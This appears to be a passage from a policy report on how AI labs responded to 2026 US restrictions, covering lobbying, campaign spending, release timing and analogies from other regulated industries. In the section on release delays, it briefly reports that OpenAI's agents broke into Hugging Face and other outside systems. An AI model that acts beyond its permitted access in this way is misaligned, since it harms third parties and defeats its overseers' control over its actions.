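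The older technology companies are a useful comparison because officials did not restrict their models. The 2025 averages in the next table are calculated from annual totals. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gives those totals for Google, Microsoft and Meta. Most of their 2026 figures come from two Axios articles, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Microsoft's first-quarter figure is calculated from the 13% second-quarter rise reported in Stan (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*.

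| Company | Average quarter in 2025 ($m) | Q1 2026 ($m) | Q2 2026 ($m) | Q2 2026 against the 2025 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.78 | 1.56 | 1.97 | +152% |
| OpenAI | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.20 | +61% |
| Google | 3.28 | 2.9 | 3.57 | +9% |
| Microsoft | 2.34 | 2.4 | 2.69 | +15% |
| Meta | 6.57 | 7.1 | 5.99 | −9% |

Meta spent more on lobbying in the first quarter than in the second in both years, so the drop in the spring of 2026 means little. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that it spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, almost the same as the $5.8 million that Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reported for a year earlier.

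The two labs that officials restricted raised their spending sharply, while the three companies that officials left alone did not. The reversals may not explain this difference, because the two labs were also young companies with small Washington offices. Even after its rise, Anthropic spent a third as much as Meta. Lobbyists and political experts told the Financial Times that the industry was facing more policy fights and building a more permanent presence in Washington, according to Digi.no's Norwegian summary of the newspaper's report, *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

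Lobbying on AI was growing quickly overall. Lobbying firms earned a record $37.2 million from AI-related work in the last quarter of 2025, 38% more than a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, more than tripled its quarterly spending in the year to early 2026, from $123,000 to $420,000, as data centres became unpopular. Axios reports that the chip-makers Nvidia and AMD kept their spending steady over the same year, even though they were lobbying on changes to the export rules. The end of the diffusion rule was a reversal that had affected both companies directly, though in their favour.

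### Whom the lobbyists met, and what about

Companies must list the subjects they lobbied on and the parts of government they contacted, and Anthropic's lists changed in ways that growth alone doesn't explain. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed military procurement, supply chain risk and "acceptable use policy", the three main issues in its dispute with the Pentagon, and said it had contacted the House, the Senate and the White House. In the second quarter, according to Axios, its lobbyists also met officials at the Commerce Department, which sent the June directive, and the Treasury, whose secretary took Andy Jassy's call. They concentrated on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards.

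Some of those meetings may have happened before 12 June, since the report gives no dates and the Treasury had been dealing with Mythos since the spring. Anthropic had also been lobbying on export controls for other reasons, including to stop foreign competitors from copying its models. But if Anthropic had only been expanding its lobbying as it grew, it would have had less reason to add those two departments that quarter.

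The subjects OpenAI lobbied on hardly changed from the first quarter to the second, although officials had just restricted GPT-5.6. Axios lists copyright, cybersecurity, cloud computing and infrastructure among the subjects for the first quarter, and the same four plus privacy for the second. OpenAI may have dealt with the restriction through Sam Altman's own meetings, which may not appear in a lobbying report.

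Anthropic began hiring more lobbyists before the June directive, and some of the hiring came before the Pentagon's ultimatum. It hired three more outside lobbying firms between 1 November 2025 and 1 January 2026, according to federal registrations. In early 2026 it also listed three new in-house lobbyists. One had been President Biden's liaison with the Senate. Another had worked at the Defense Department until January 2025 and in a congressional office until January 2026, so he joined at about the time the dispute over military use was escalating.

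Both men had worked for Democrats, which suits a company preparing for a possible change of control in Congress. A lab that mainly wanted to reach the few officials around Trump would have hired Republicans, though Anthropic did pay outside firms founded by Republican lobbyists. It has also appointed its first chief global affairs officer. The appointment gives Anthropic someone senior enough to deal with cabinet secretaries, but the company may equally have been catching up with OpenAI, which already had such an officer.

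The labs had many other reasons to lobby in the third quarter, none of which required a policy reversal. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a month in which Amodei called on the industry to slow down, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and Republican senators blocked attempts to speed up passage of two AI safety bills. Florida was trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. The labs lobbied on antitrust law that quarter, according to Gold, probably because an agreement among competitors to slow down could violate it.

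### The midterm campaign groups

AI companies and their investors spent far more on elections than on lobbying. Most of the money went through super PACs, campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. OpenAI, Anthropic and a few executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and groups that hide their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). In July, Quartz had put the industry's super PAC commitments higher, at $265 million or more, presumably because it counted more donors.

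| Group | Main backers | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife | One national set of light rules in place of state AI laws |
| Public First Action | Anthropic, with $40 million | Stronger safety rules for AI |
| American Technology Excellence Project and Meta California | Meta | State politicians friendly to the technology industry |

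The first two groups fought each other most openly in a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan in late June. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had sponsored New York's AI safety law. According to Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, groups with ties to Anthropic spent $10 million supporting him, including $3 million from Public First Action. Leading the Future attacked him, and he lost to Micah Lasher.

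Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer, judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and that the pro-safety groups, Anthropic's side, had done well. It also judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Groups that backed winners in a landslide can't take much credit for those wins, so the results are weak evidence of what the money achieved.

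### Why the campaign money is weak evidence

Most of this political operation existed before the 2026 reversals. Issue One, a political reform group, counted at least three new super PACs with major technology donors, including Meta's, between July and September 2025. Leading the Future started that August with more than $100 million in commitments. Anthropic announced its first $20 million for Public First Action on 12 February 2026, twelve days before Hegseth's ultimatum. The two sides had, however, been arguing since the autumn.

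The second $20 million arrived in late July, about six weeks after the directive. It may have been a response to the directive, but donors who want a group to have money for the autumn campaign also give in late July. Earle reports that Public First Action had spent little of its money by mid-September.

State bills and a possible federal override of state law explain these groups better than the reversals do. A company that sells in fifty states may have to follow many different rules, and the ban on state laws that the Senate rejected in 2025 could return in any Congress. The two main groups also wanted opposite things from Congress. If fear of sudden orders had driven the spending, OpenAI's president and Anthropic might have agreed on at least some of it, since officials had restricted both companies' models.

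The choice of recipients supports the same conclusion. A member of the House can't lift an export control, and the officials who can are appointed rather than elected. A donation to the president's own political group would be stronger evidence of an attempt to buy access. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, but that was in 2025, when federal policy was moving in OpenAI's favour.

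Still, companies might spend on Congress because they no longer trust the president's promises. Only a new law can replace a statute, so a donor who wanted predictable rules after June had good reason to support candidates who would write them. An ordinary wish to shape legislation would produce the same spending, and at least 99 AI bills were before Congress in October, according to a count that POGO cites.

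### Political risk and lobbying in other industries

Research on other industries supports the idea that companies spend more on politics when they fear political risk, though the usual effect is much smaller than the growth at Anthropic. *Firm-Level Political Risk* (Hassan, Hollander, van Lent and Tahoun, 2019) measures a company's political risk by the share of its quarterly results calls that managers and analysts spend discussing it. The study covers 178,173 call transcripts from 7,357 listed companies between 2002 and 2016. A computer identified these discussions by finding two-word phrases typical of political writing, such as those in a textbook on American politics, within ten words of "risk", "uncertainty" or a synonym.

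The economists then compared this measure with what the companies did. When a company's political risk rose by one standard deviation, a large but not extraordinary increase, its lobbying was about 19% higher and its campaign donations about 9% higher. Its investment rate was lower by 1.4% of the average company's rate, and its hiring growth was lower by 11.5% of the average. More than 90% of the variation in risk was specific to individual companies rather than shared across an industry or the economy at a given time.

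That last result fits the events of 2026, when the government treated Anthropic, OpenAI and Google quite differently in the same months. The economists also found that when a company talked more about risk on one subject, such as health care or trade, it tended to lobby more on that subject in the next quarter, but not on others. Anthropic's turn towards procurement and export controls fits this pattern.

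Anthropic's quarterly lobbying more than doubled between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026. If a typical jump in political risk goes with 19% more lobbying, either Anthropic's risk rose far more than usual or most of the increase had other causes. The study shows a correlation, and although it controls for good and bad political news, managers may talk about a risk partly because they have already decided to lobby on it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has held public calls of this kind. If they list their shares, anyone will be able to apply the same measure to them.

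Whether a company lobbies depends on its past lobbying as well as its fears. In *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying* (2014), Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra followed 3,260 listed American companies from 1998 to 2006. Only about a tenth lobbied in a typical year, but a company that lobbied one year had a 92% chance of lobbying the next. Big companies tend to lobby every year because of their size, so the economists used a statistical model to account for size and other lasting differences between companies. Past lobbying still made present lobbying more likely. They concluded that starting to lobby costs much more than continuing, because a company first has to find lobbyists, learn the rules and get to know officials.

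One study examined how companies' lobbying responded to a sudden change in immigration policy. The yearly limit on H-1B visas for skilled foreign workers fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in late 2003, when a temporary increase expired. Companies that relied on the visas and already lobbied on other issues began lobbying on immigration, but few companies that had never lobbied started to do so.

Anthropic and OpenAI already had lobbyists by early 2024, so in 2026 they could respond quickly by redirecting them. A lab can shift its whole team onto export controls without spending more, which is another reason to look at subjects and contacts instead of spending totals. Keeping lobbyists on staff also means that lobbying may stay high long after the threat has passed. If Anthropic is still spending $2 million a quarter in 2028, for example, that would not be evidence that it still fears the 18-day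 directive.

### The crypto industry's example

Campaign Legal Center argues that the AI donors are closely following the model of the cryptocurrency industry, which also complained about unpredictable officials. The US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), let the trading platform Coinbase go public in April 2021, then sued it in June 2023 for running much the same business without registering as an exchange. Coinbase had asked the SEC in 2022 to write rules for digital assets, and the agency refused. The SEC brought 46 crypto enforcement actions in 2023, up from 30 the year before, according to the consultancy Cornerstone Research.

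The crypto industry responded with a super PAC called Fairshake. Coinbase, Andreessen Horowitz and Ripple, a payments company the SEC had sued in 2020, each gave it tens of millions of dollars. Fairshake and two sister groups spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections, including about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto critic who chaired the banking committee. Brown lost, and nearly all the candidates the groups supported won, though many ran in safe seats. In February 2025 the SEC dropped its case against Coinbase, and that July Trump signed the first major federal law on crypto.

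Crypto is the best precedent for the claim that a crackdown without clear rules leads companies to spend on politics, because two of the three main donors were defendants. But executives of the crypto exchange FTX gave more than $70 million in the 2022 election cycle, before most of the lawsuits, and Andreessen Horowitz gave large sums without being sued. The spending also doesn't fully explain the later change in policy, since Trump had promised during his campaign to dismiss the SEC's chairman.

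The AI industry borrowed people as well as methods from the crypto industry. Josh Vlasto, an adviser to Fairshake, helps to lead Leading the Future, and Andreessen Horowitz funded both. These ties help explain the timing of the AI groups, whose founders saw the approach work well in November 2024 and copied it within a year, without waiting for the government to turn against them. The AI groups had a harder task because AI companies disagreed with each other and their technology was unpopular, whereas crypto companies broadly agreed on what they wanted and few voters cared enough to object.

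### Labs that can't afford Washington

Small labs can't respond to a reversal in the same way. A developer that earns $20,000 a day from its models would save $36,000 if good contacts shortened an 18-day suspension by a tenth. Anthropic spent $100,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2024, when its team was tiny. So even if a suspension were certain, lobbying that is cheap insurance for a large lab would cost a small one more than it could hope to save.

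The visa study supports the same conclusion, because the companies that responded to the sudden change were mostly those that already had lobbyists. Issue One counted a combined 324 lobbyists paid by Google's parent Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026. A company new to lobbying would have to compete with them for the attention of the same few officials.

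A small lab can join a trade association and share the cost of lobbying. That may help it win a better general rule, but an association can't easily ask for an exception for only one of its members. The lab can also sue, as one of Anthropic's customers did in June, or rent a larger company's model and leave the lobbying to that company. For now a small lab faces less risk, because officials have restricted only the most capable models.

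Public records would omit much of a small lab's response to a reversal. A company doesn't have to register its own lobbyists until it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on them, so a founder who flies to Washington twice to lobby the Commerce Department may never appear in the records.

### Separating reversals from growth

The best available comparison is between Anthropic and OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026, because the Pentagon's designation hit only Anthropic and both companies were growing fast. Anthropic's spending rose by 86% on the previous quarter and OpenAI's by 15%. But Anthropic had been growing faster for two years, and its previous quarter had been unusually low. After subtracting each lab's own straight-line trend, Anthropic spent about $380,000 more than expected from the comparison with OpenAI. With percentage trends instead, it spent about $100,000 less. The dispute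 therefore added between nothing and a few hundred thousand dollars to that quarter's total, a trivial amount for a company of Anthropic's size.

A better test would also include other young technology companies whose sales were rising as quickly but whose products officials had left alone. It would track, from 2024 onwards, the share of each company's lobbying that concerned export controls, or that went to the Commerce Department. If reversals matter, that share should jump at Anthropic and OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026 and stay about the same at the other companies.

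American lobbying reports are barely detailed enough to answer this question. Companies give one total for the quarter, not an amount for each subject. In its report for early 2026, Anthropic listed the same seven lobbyists and the same three government bodies under computing, science and defence, so readers could not tell which lobbyists had worked on the Pentagon dispute and which on children's online safety. Officials' diaries would be more useful, because they would show how soon after the directive each lab asked for a meeting, and with whom.

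## Have releases slowed?

The government held up individual models for two or three weeks in June and July 2026, but no lasting slowdown followed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind released eight new flagship models between the June directive and late November. The way the labs launch models has changed more than their pace. Until April 2026 they released each new flagship to the public immediately, but since June they have released about half to a small group first.

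### Flagship releases since January 2025

The table below lists general-purpose models that were their lab's best when they came out. Dates up to mid-August 2026 come from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index of ability. A model qualifies if it scored higher on that index than its lab's earlier models. The table leaves out Google's small Flash models, updates under an old name, and "Pro" versions that run the same model with more computing power. It includes Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos, although Epoch AI does not score it. The later rows are based on announcements and press reports, so the choice of models there is less strict. A few of Epoch AI's dates are some days later than the lab's announcement.

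| First outside access | Lab | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.0 Pro | Public |
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Public |
| 31 March 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Public |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | Public |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Public |
| 5 August 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | Public |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | Public |
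| 29 September 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Public |
| 18 November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | Public |
| 24 November 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Public |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | Public |
| 5 February 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Public |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.3 Codex | Public |
| 19 February 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Public |
| 5 March 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | Public |
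| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | About 40 partners; never public |
| 16 April 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | Public |
| 23 April 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | Public |
| 28 May 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | Public |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | Public; off the market from 12 June to 1 July |
| 26 June 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | About 20 customers; public on 9 July |
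| 1 September 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | Public |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Selected organisations; paying customers promised access within days |
| 30 September 2026 | Google | Gemini 4 Argon | Vetted cyber defenders; public on 13 October |
| 28 October 2026 | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | Vetted cyber defenders; public on 10 November |
| By 17 November 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | Public |
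| 17 November 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | Public |
| 18 November 2026 | Google | Gemini 4 Neon | No limited stage reported |

The next table gives the average number of days between consecutive flagship releases, counting each gap in the period when the later model came out. It leaves out Mythos Preview because that model was never released to the public.

| Lab | 2025 | January to 12 June 2026 | After 12 June 2026 |
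|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 68 | 49 | 81 at most |
| OpenAI | 120 | 44 | 69 |
| Google | 143 | 93 | 91 |

Anthropic and OpenAI have released flagship models less often since June than in the first half of 2026, when both were launching unusually fast. Compared with 2025, OpenAI and Google have sped up and Anthropic has slowed a little. The averages behind these comparisons are unreliable because each lab has had only two or three gaps between releases since June. Google's average of 91 days, for example, comes from gaps of 223, 28 and 21 days.

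Anthropic's figure also depends on what counts as a flagship. According to Evertune's release tracker, the company released Claude Opus 5 in July, which came close to Fable 5 at about half the price, and in September it released Claude Opus 5.5, which matched Fable 5.1 on most tasks. If both count, Anthropic's average gap since June falls to 40 days at most, the shortest in its row.

Another way to look for a slowdown is to measure how long the public waited for each new best model. Fable 5 set the record on Epoch AI's index on 9 June, and nothing had beaten it by 13 August, when the group's list ends. If Fable 5.1 beat it on 1 September, the wait lasted 84 days. That would be the longest since early 2025, when labs took 104 days to beat OpenAI's o1. The public probably did wait slightly longer than usual for a better model in the summer of 2026.

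The slowdown was much milder than the "almost complete moratorium" that Saif Khan described in late June, a phrase that fitted only the most capable models. On Epoch AI's list, the three labs went 50 days without a release, from 17 December 2025 to 5 February 2026, when no order was in force. Their next release after the directive to Anthropic came 18 days later.

### A crowded summer and autumn

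*July 2026 AI Releases* (Sankrityayan, 2026) reports that July was the busiest month yet for frontier releases. The restrictions caused some of this rush, since GPT-5.6 would otherwise have gone on general sale in June.

The July rush is weak evidence for Nancy Stokey's prediction that firms carry out their postponed projects together once they know the new policy. The government did not finish its framework until the end of July, so labs waiting for it had no reason to launch before August. Several July releases also came from Chinese developers, which had little reason to wait for US policy.

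The early September releases fit the prediction better. Anthropic and OpenAI released Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra within two days of each other, about a month after officials were due to discuss the framework with the industry. A lab that submitted a model in early August and gave the government the full 30 days of access under the 2 June order would have launched in early September. But Anthropic's 84-day gap between releases was close to its gaps in early 2025, and OpenAI gave another reason for Astra's timing.

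Google then released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks (杨, 2026, *奇袭GPT-6.2！谷歌迄今最强Gemini登场*), from Argon on 30 September to Neon on 18 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*). The one missing from the table is Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which *Gemini 4 Neon explained* (Ellis, 2026) lists among Google's November releases. A company that feared another sudden order would be unlikely to release so many models so quickly, unless it thought it knew what officials would accept.

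OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra the day before Neon. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that paying ChatGPT users and developers got access at the same time. Some early testers complained that the model got stuck in unproductive loops and abandoned tasks too soon. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026). If OpenAI was still changing the model days before launch, it was probably in a hurry. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI compared the model with Anthropic's Fable 5.2, so Fable 5.2 was already on the market.

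### Ordered, requested or chosen

The 18-day export control directive is the only order that held up a flagship, Fable 5.

The clearest delay at the government's request is the 13-day preview of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had expected to add more companies in the second week, according to Axios, and said officials supported a wide launch if further tests raised no concerns. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, from the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, notes that on the day the preview began, the government also let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. That was about five times as many as had access to GPT-5.6.

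The labs chose the other delays themselves, or at least said they did. The most important is Anthropic's decision of 7 April 2026 to give Mythos Preview only to about 40 organisations doing defensive security work. A week later, OpenAI gave a specialised cybersecurity model only to approved users, as Evertune records. Trump signed his order on frontier models eight weeks after Anthropic's decision, and the directive followed ten days after that, so labs were already staggering the release of models with strong hacking abilities before officials asked them to. The Information noted that the GPT-5.6 preview in June resembled the April release of Mythos.

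Anthropic was already in dispute with the Pentagon by April, but the dispute was about military contracts and gave the company no obvious reason to keep a model from the public. Officials did affect the Mythos release later, when the White House reportedly stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access. Officials can therefore prolong a delay that a lab chose to begin.

The longest delay in the period, to Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro, had little to do with US government policy. Google said in May that it expected to release the model in June. In July Bloomberg reported that it was months behind schedule, partly because it was weak at coding. According to Search Engine Journal's summary of that report, *Google Delays Gemini 3.5 Pro Over Coding Issues*, Google had updated the training data in late June to improve the model's coding, but the results were disappointing. Google had still not released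 the model by 3 September. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google had discarded internal versions because they improved too little on Flash.

eWeek's *Google Promised Gemini 3.5 Pro by June, but It's Still Not Here* quotes a Google spokesperson as saying the company was "productively engaged with the U.S. government on model testing", so the delay could have had a political cause. But Google kept releasing cheaper models throughout the summer, and ten current and former employees described frustration at falling behind competitors. Their complaints would probably have been different if Google had finished the model and was holding it back over legal concerns.

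OpenAI had its own reason for delaying GPT-6 Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that the company postponed the launch by an unspecified time to add safeguards after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations, and promised paying users access over the following days (Willison, *GPT‑6 Astra*, 2026). Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's risk framework, and the early users were supposed to fix vulnerabilities before everyone else got access (Semafor, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026).

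OpenAI had also submitted Astra to the government for review. It told Fortune that the limited start would give it time to add computing capacity for such a large model. So OpenAI had at least three reasons to stagger the launch, and outsiders cannot tell how many days each added. The delay probably did the company some harm, since an analyst thought it had fallen behind its competitors' "breakneck pace", according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

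Google's two limited launches are harder still to classify. Google gave Argon first to members of Fairwind, a programme that gives governments and trusted organisations early access to its security tools. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that abilities at this level required "a phased approach". According to Riley's *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (2026), the company was still strengthening safeguards against misuse and taking part in the government's voluntary process for access before release. Google launched Carbon the same way, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*. Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026) noted that Google had already limited a smaller security model to governments and selected partners in July.

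Argon reached the public 13 days after its first release, and the GPT-5.6 preview also lasted 13 days. Carbon's wider launch, covered in *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world* (Moon, 2026), came after the same interval. The 2 June order sets no length for the partner stage. The match may be chance, since many software companies plan in two-week cycles. But Google has seen a draft of the government's unpublished framework, and the intervals might reflect something in it or an informal understanding with officials.

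While the public waited for Argon, thousands of Google employees were using it for tasks such as rewriting old code and finding wasted memory in the company's data centres. This internal use reduced what Google lost by delaying. But Google made Argon available to paying customers within two weeks, so any advantage from keeping the model to itself cannot have outweighed the lost sales for long.

Government action clearly caused less than five weeks of release delays in total, across two companies, not counting models that were never released to the public. The delay to Gemini 3.5 Pro alone was more than twice as long.

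### The September calls to slow down

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Both companies acted voluntarily, and the June directive probably did not cause either decision. Anthropic had called for a coordinated slowdown before the directive, and OpenAI acted after its agents broke into outside systems over the summer.

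A lab executive who calls for a slowdown may also have commercial motives. The leading lab gains if every lab stops, while its rivals gain if it stops alone. Calling for caution may also please officials. These motives are hard to separate from sincere concern, but they could all exist without an abrupt change of policy.

The calls also had no visible effect on releases that month. The three labs launched nine language models in September, six of them between the 22nd and the 30th. A pause in training would take months to affect releases, because the models released in November had probably begun training well before September. If OpenAI's pause delayed any releases, the gap should appear in 2027.

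On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

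American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, but a company may decide on its own to sell less or later. The subscribers would have to show that there was an agreement, and they may struggle to show that they lost anything in a month with so many launches. But even a weak lawsuit makes coordination riskier. If labs can't safely agree to wait, a lab that waits must do so alone and lose customers to its competitors.

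### Italy and the European Union

Companies had faced sudden or unpredictable restrictions on AI in Europe before. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. The regulator said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI switched ChatGPT off in Italy. On 12 April the Garante published a list of conditions, and on 28 April OpenAI restored the service with clearer privacy notices, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and an age check for new users.

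The order was sudden, but it applied a law that had been in force since 2018, so it was not strictly a policy reversal. It also differed from the June directive in that the Garante published its reasons and then its conditions. OpenAI knew by the second week what it had to do, but ChatGPT was still unavailable for about four weeks, longer than Fable 5 was.

OpenAI has kept ChatGPT available in Italy since then. The Garante continued its investigation and fined the company €15 million in December 2024, and OpenAI appealed. The company has sometimes launched products later in the European Union than in the United States. Sora, its video generator, reached American users in December 2024 and the EU at the end of February 2025. But EU-wide rules on data and online platforms probably explain such delays better than the four-week suspension in Italy does.

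Meta's case more closely fits the argument that unpredictable rules delay releases, because the company itself cited unpredictability. In June 2024, after Ireland's data protection regulator intervened, Meta paused plans to train its models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. In July it told Axios that it would keep its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". When Meta released these models in September 2024 as part of Llama 3.2, its licence excluded companies and individuals based in the EU, although Meta continued to offer them text-only models.

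Some of the uncertainty cleared up in December 2024, when European data protection authorities issued a joint opinion on AI training. Meta introduced its AI assistant in the EU in March 2025 and began training on Europeans' public posts that May. This timing fits a company that had been waiting for clearer rules. But Meta still excluded EU companies from its multimodal Llama 4 models in April 2025. It may have found the rules too vague or too strict, or it may have been pressing European politicians to loosen them.

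Neither case shows how a lab would behave if its own government were unpredictable, because both companies could still sell elsewhere. GovAI found that European delays have become rarer, which suggests that companies eventually adapt to a difficult regulator as long as it stays roughly the same.

### Medical devices and the cost of going first

In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Dora Stern compared how long the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took to approve the first high-risk medical device of each type with how long it took to approve later devices of the same type. The first devices took 34% longer, or 7.2 months, which implies approval times of about 28 months for them and 21 months for later devices. Stern estimated that a delay of this length adds at least 7% to the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market.

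Pioneers seem to have waited longer largely because neither they nor the regulator knew what an application should contain, rather than because new technology is hard to judge. Stern found that approval times had little to do with how technically novel a device was, and that they fell noticeably once the FDA published objective guidelines for that type of device. Small companies were less likely to be pioneers, as one would expect if the extra delay was harder for them to bear.

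The summer of 2026 loosely fits this pattern. Anthropic went first and had the longest interruption, OpenAI followed with a shorter preview, and by November OpenAI could launch GPT-6.2 Astra without a preview. Officials and labs may have been learning from each case. If Stern's result applies to AI, publishing the federal framework would shorten delays most for developers that have not yet taken a model through the process.

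The comparison fails in three ways. A device maker needs approval before it can sell, so Stern measured the regulator's delay rather than a company's decision to wait. FDA reviewers see many devices of the same type, whereas officials have reviewed only a few frontier models, each with new abilities. A pacemaker can still sell for years after a seven-month delay, but an AI model may be two generations out of date by then. This time pressure gives officials a reason to decide quickly and labs a reason to concede whatever will get a model released.

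### Wind farms and an expiring tax credit

*Impact of Public Policy Uncertainty on Renewable Energy Investment* (Barradale, 2010) examines companies that chose to delay investment. Since the 1990s, the United States had given wind farms a tax credit of roughly two cents for each kilowatt-hour produced in their first ten years. Congress let the credit expire in mid-1999, at the end of 2001 and at the end of 2003, and renewed it some months later each time. New wind capacity fell by more than 90% in 2000 and by about three-quarters in 2002 and 2004, but recovered after each drop.

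Barradale argued that the slumps came from uncertainty about whether Congress would bring back the credit. Many people had instead concluded that wind farms weren't viable without it. Before building a wind farm, a developer usually signs a long-term contract to sell the power to a utility. Suppose the developer needs 6 cents per kilowatt-hour without the credit and 4 cents with it. If they agree on 4 cents and Congress doesn't renew the credit, the developer loses 2 cents on every kilowatt-hour. If they agree on 6 cents and Congress does renew it, the utility overpays by 2 cents. Both would rather wait a few months, even if the project would be worth building at either price.

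Barradale also surveyed energy professionals about how stable they considered different kinds of government support. Her argument about contracts is persuasive, but the slumps alone can't prove it. Congress brought the credit back within about ten months each time, so nobody saw what developers would have built if they had known it was gone for good.

This is the option value of waiting, and it affected wind investment far more than it has visibly affected AI releases. One reason is that a wind site will still be there next year and its output won't go out of date, whereas a delayed model loses customers to competitors every week. Wind developers and utilities also had good reason to expect Congress to decide soon. Developers knew the expiry date in advance and hurried to finish projects before it, while no lab had a published deadline to beat in 2026. The wind evidence is therefore a better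 guide to how labs and their investors might treat data centres, which cost billions, last for years and depend on long contracts, than to how labs time releases.

### Drug developers and the FDA's changes of mind

The FDA reversed several decisions in 2025 and 2026, and the companies involved have described what they did next. These are individual cases without a comparison group. The accounts come mostly from the companies, because much of the communication between the FDA and applicants is confidential.

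Sarepta's gene therapy Elevidys, for a fatal muscle disease, is the closest parallel to Fable 5 because it was already on the market. The FDA had widened its approval in June 2024. On 18 July 2025, after patients treated with the company's gene therapies died of liver failure, the agency asked Sarepta to stop all shipments. Sarepta refused at first but gave way three days later, saying it needed a good working relationship with the agency. On 28 July the FDA let it resume shipments to patients who could still walk. OpenAI may also have found a regulator's request hard to refuse in June 2026, though Sarepta did initially try.

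In November 2025 uniQure, which was developing a gene therapy for Huntington's disease, said the FDA no longer agreed that a comparison with records of untreated patients could support an application for approval. The company had planned to apply in early 2026 but now could not say when it would. Its shares lost about half their value in a day.

In February 2026 the FDA refused to review Moderna's new flu vaccine, then reversed its decision within about a week. It had objected to the older vaccine that Moderna used for comparison in its trial. Moderna said this contradicted the agency's earlier advice. The FDA agreed to review the application after Moderna asked for a meeting and proposed a different route to approval for people aged 65 and over. A month before the refusal, Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, had said that the company did not plan to start new late-stage vaccine trials,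 because of opposition to vaccines among American officials.

None of the three companies held back a finished product out of fear. They argued, redesigned their applications and asked for meetings, because a drug earns nothing in the United States until the FDA approves it. The best sign of a longer-term effect is Bancel's remark, which concerned trials Moderna had not yet begun. He was also complaining partly about hostility to vaccines, which would have discouraged investment even if officials had been consistent.

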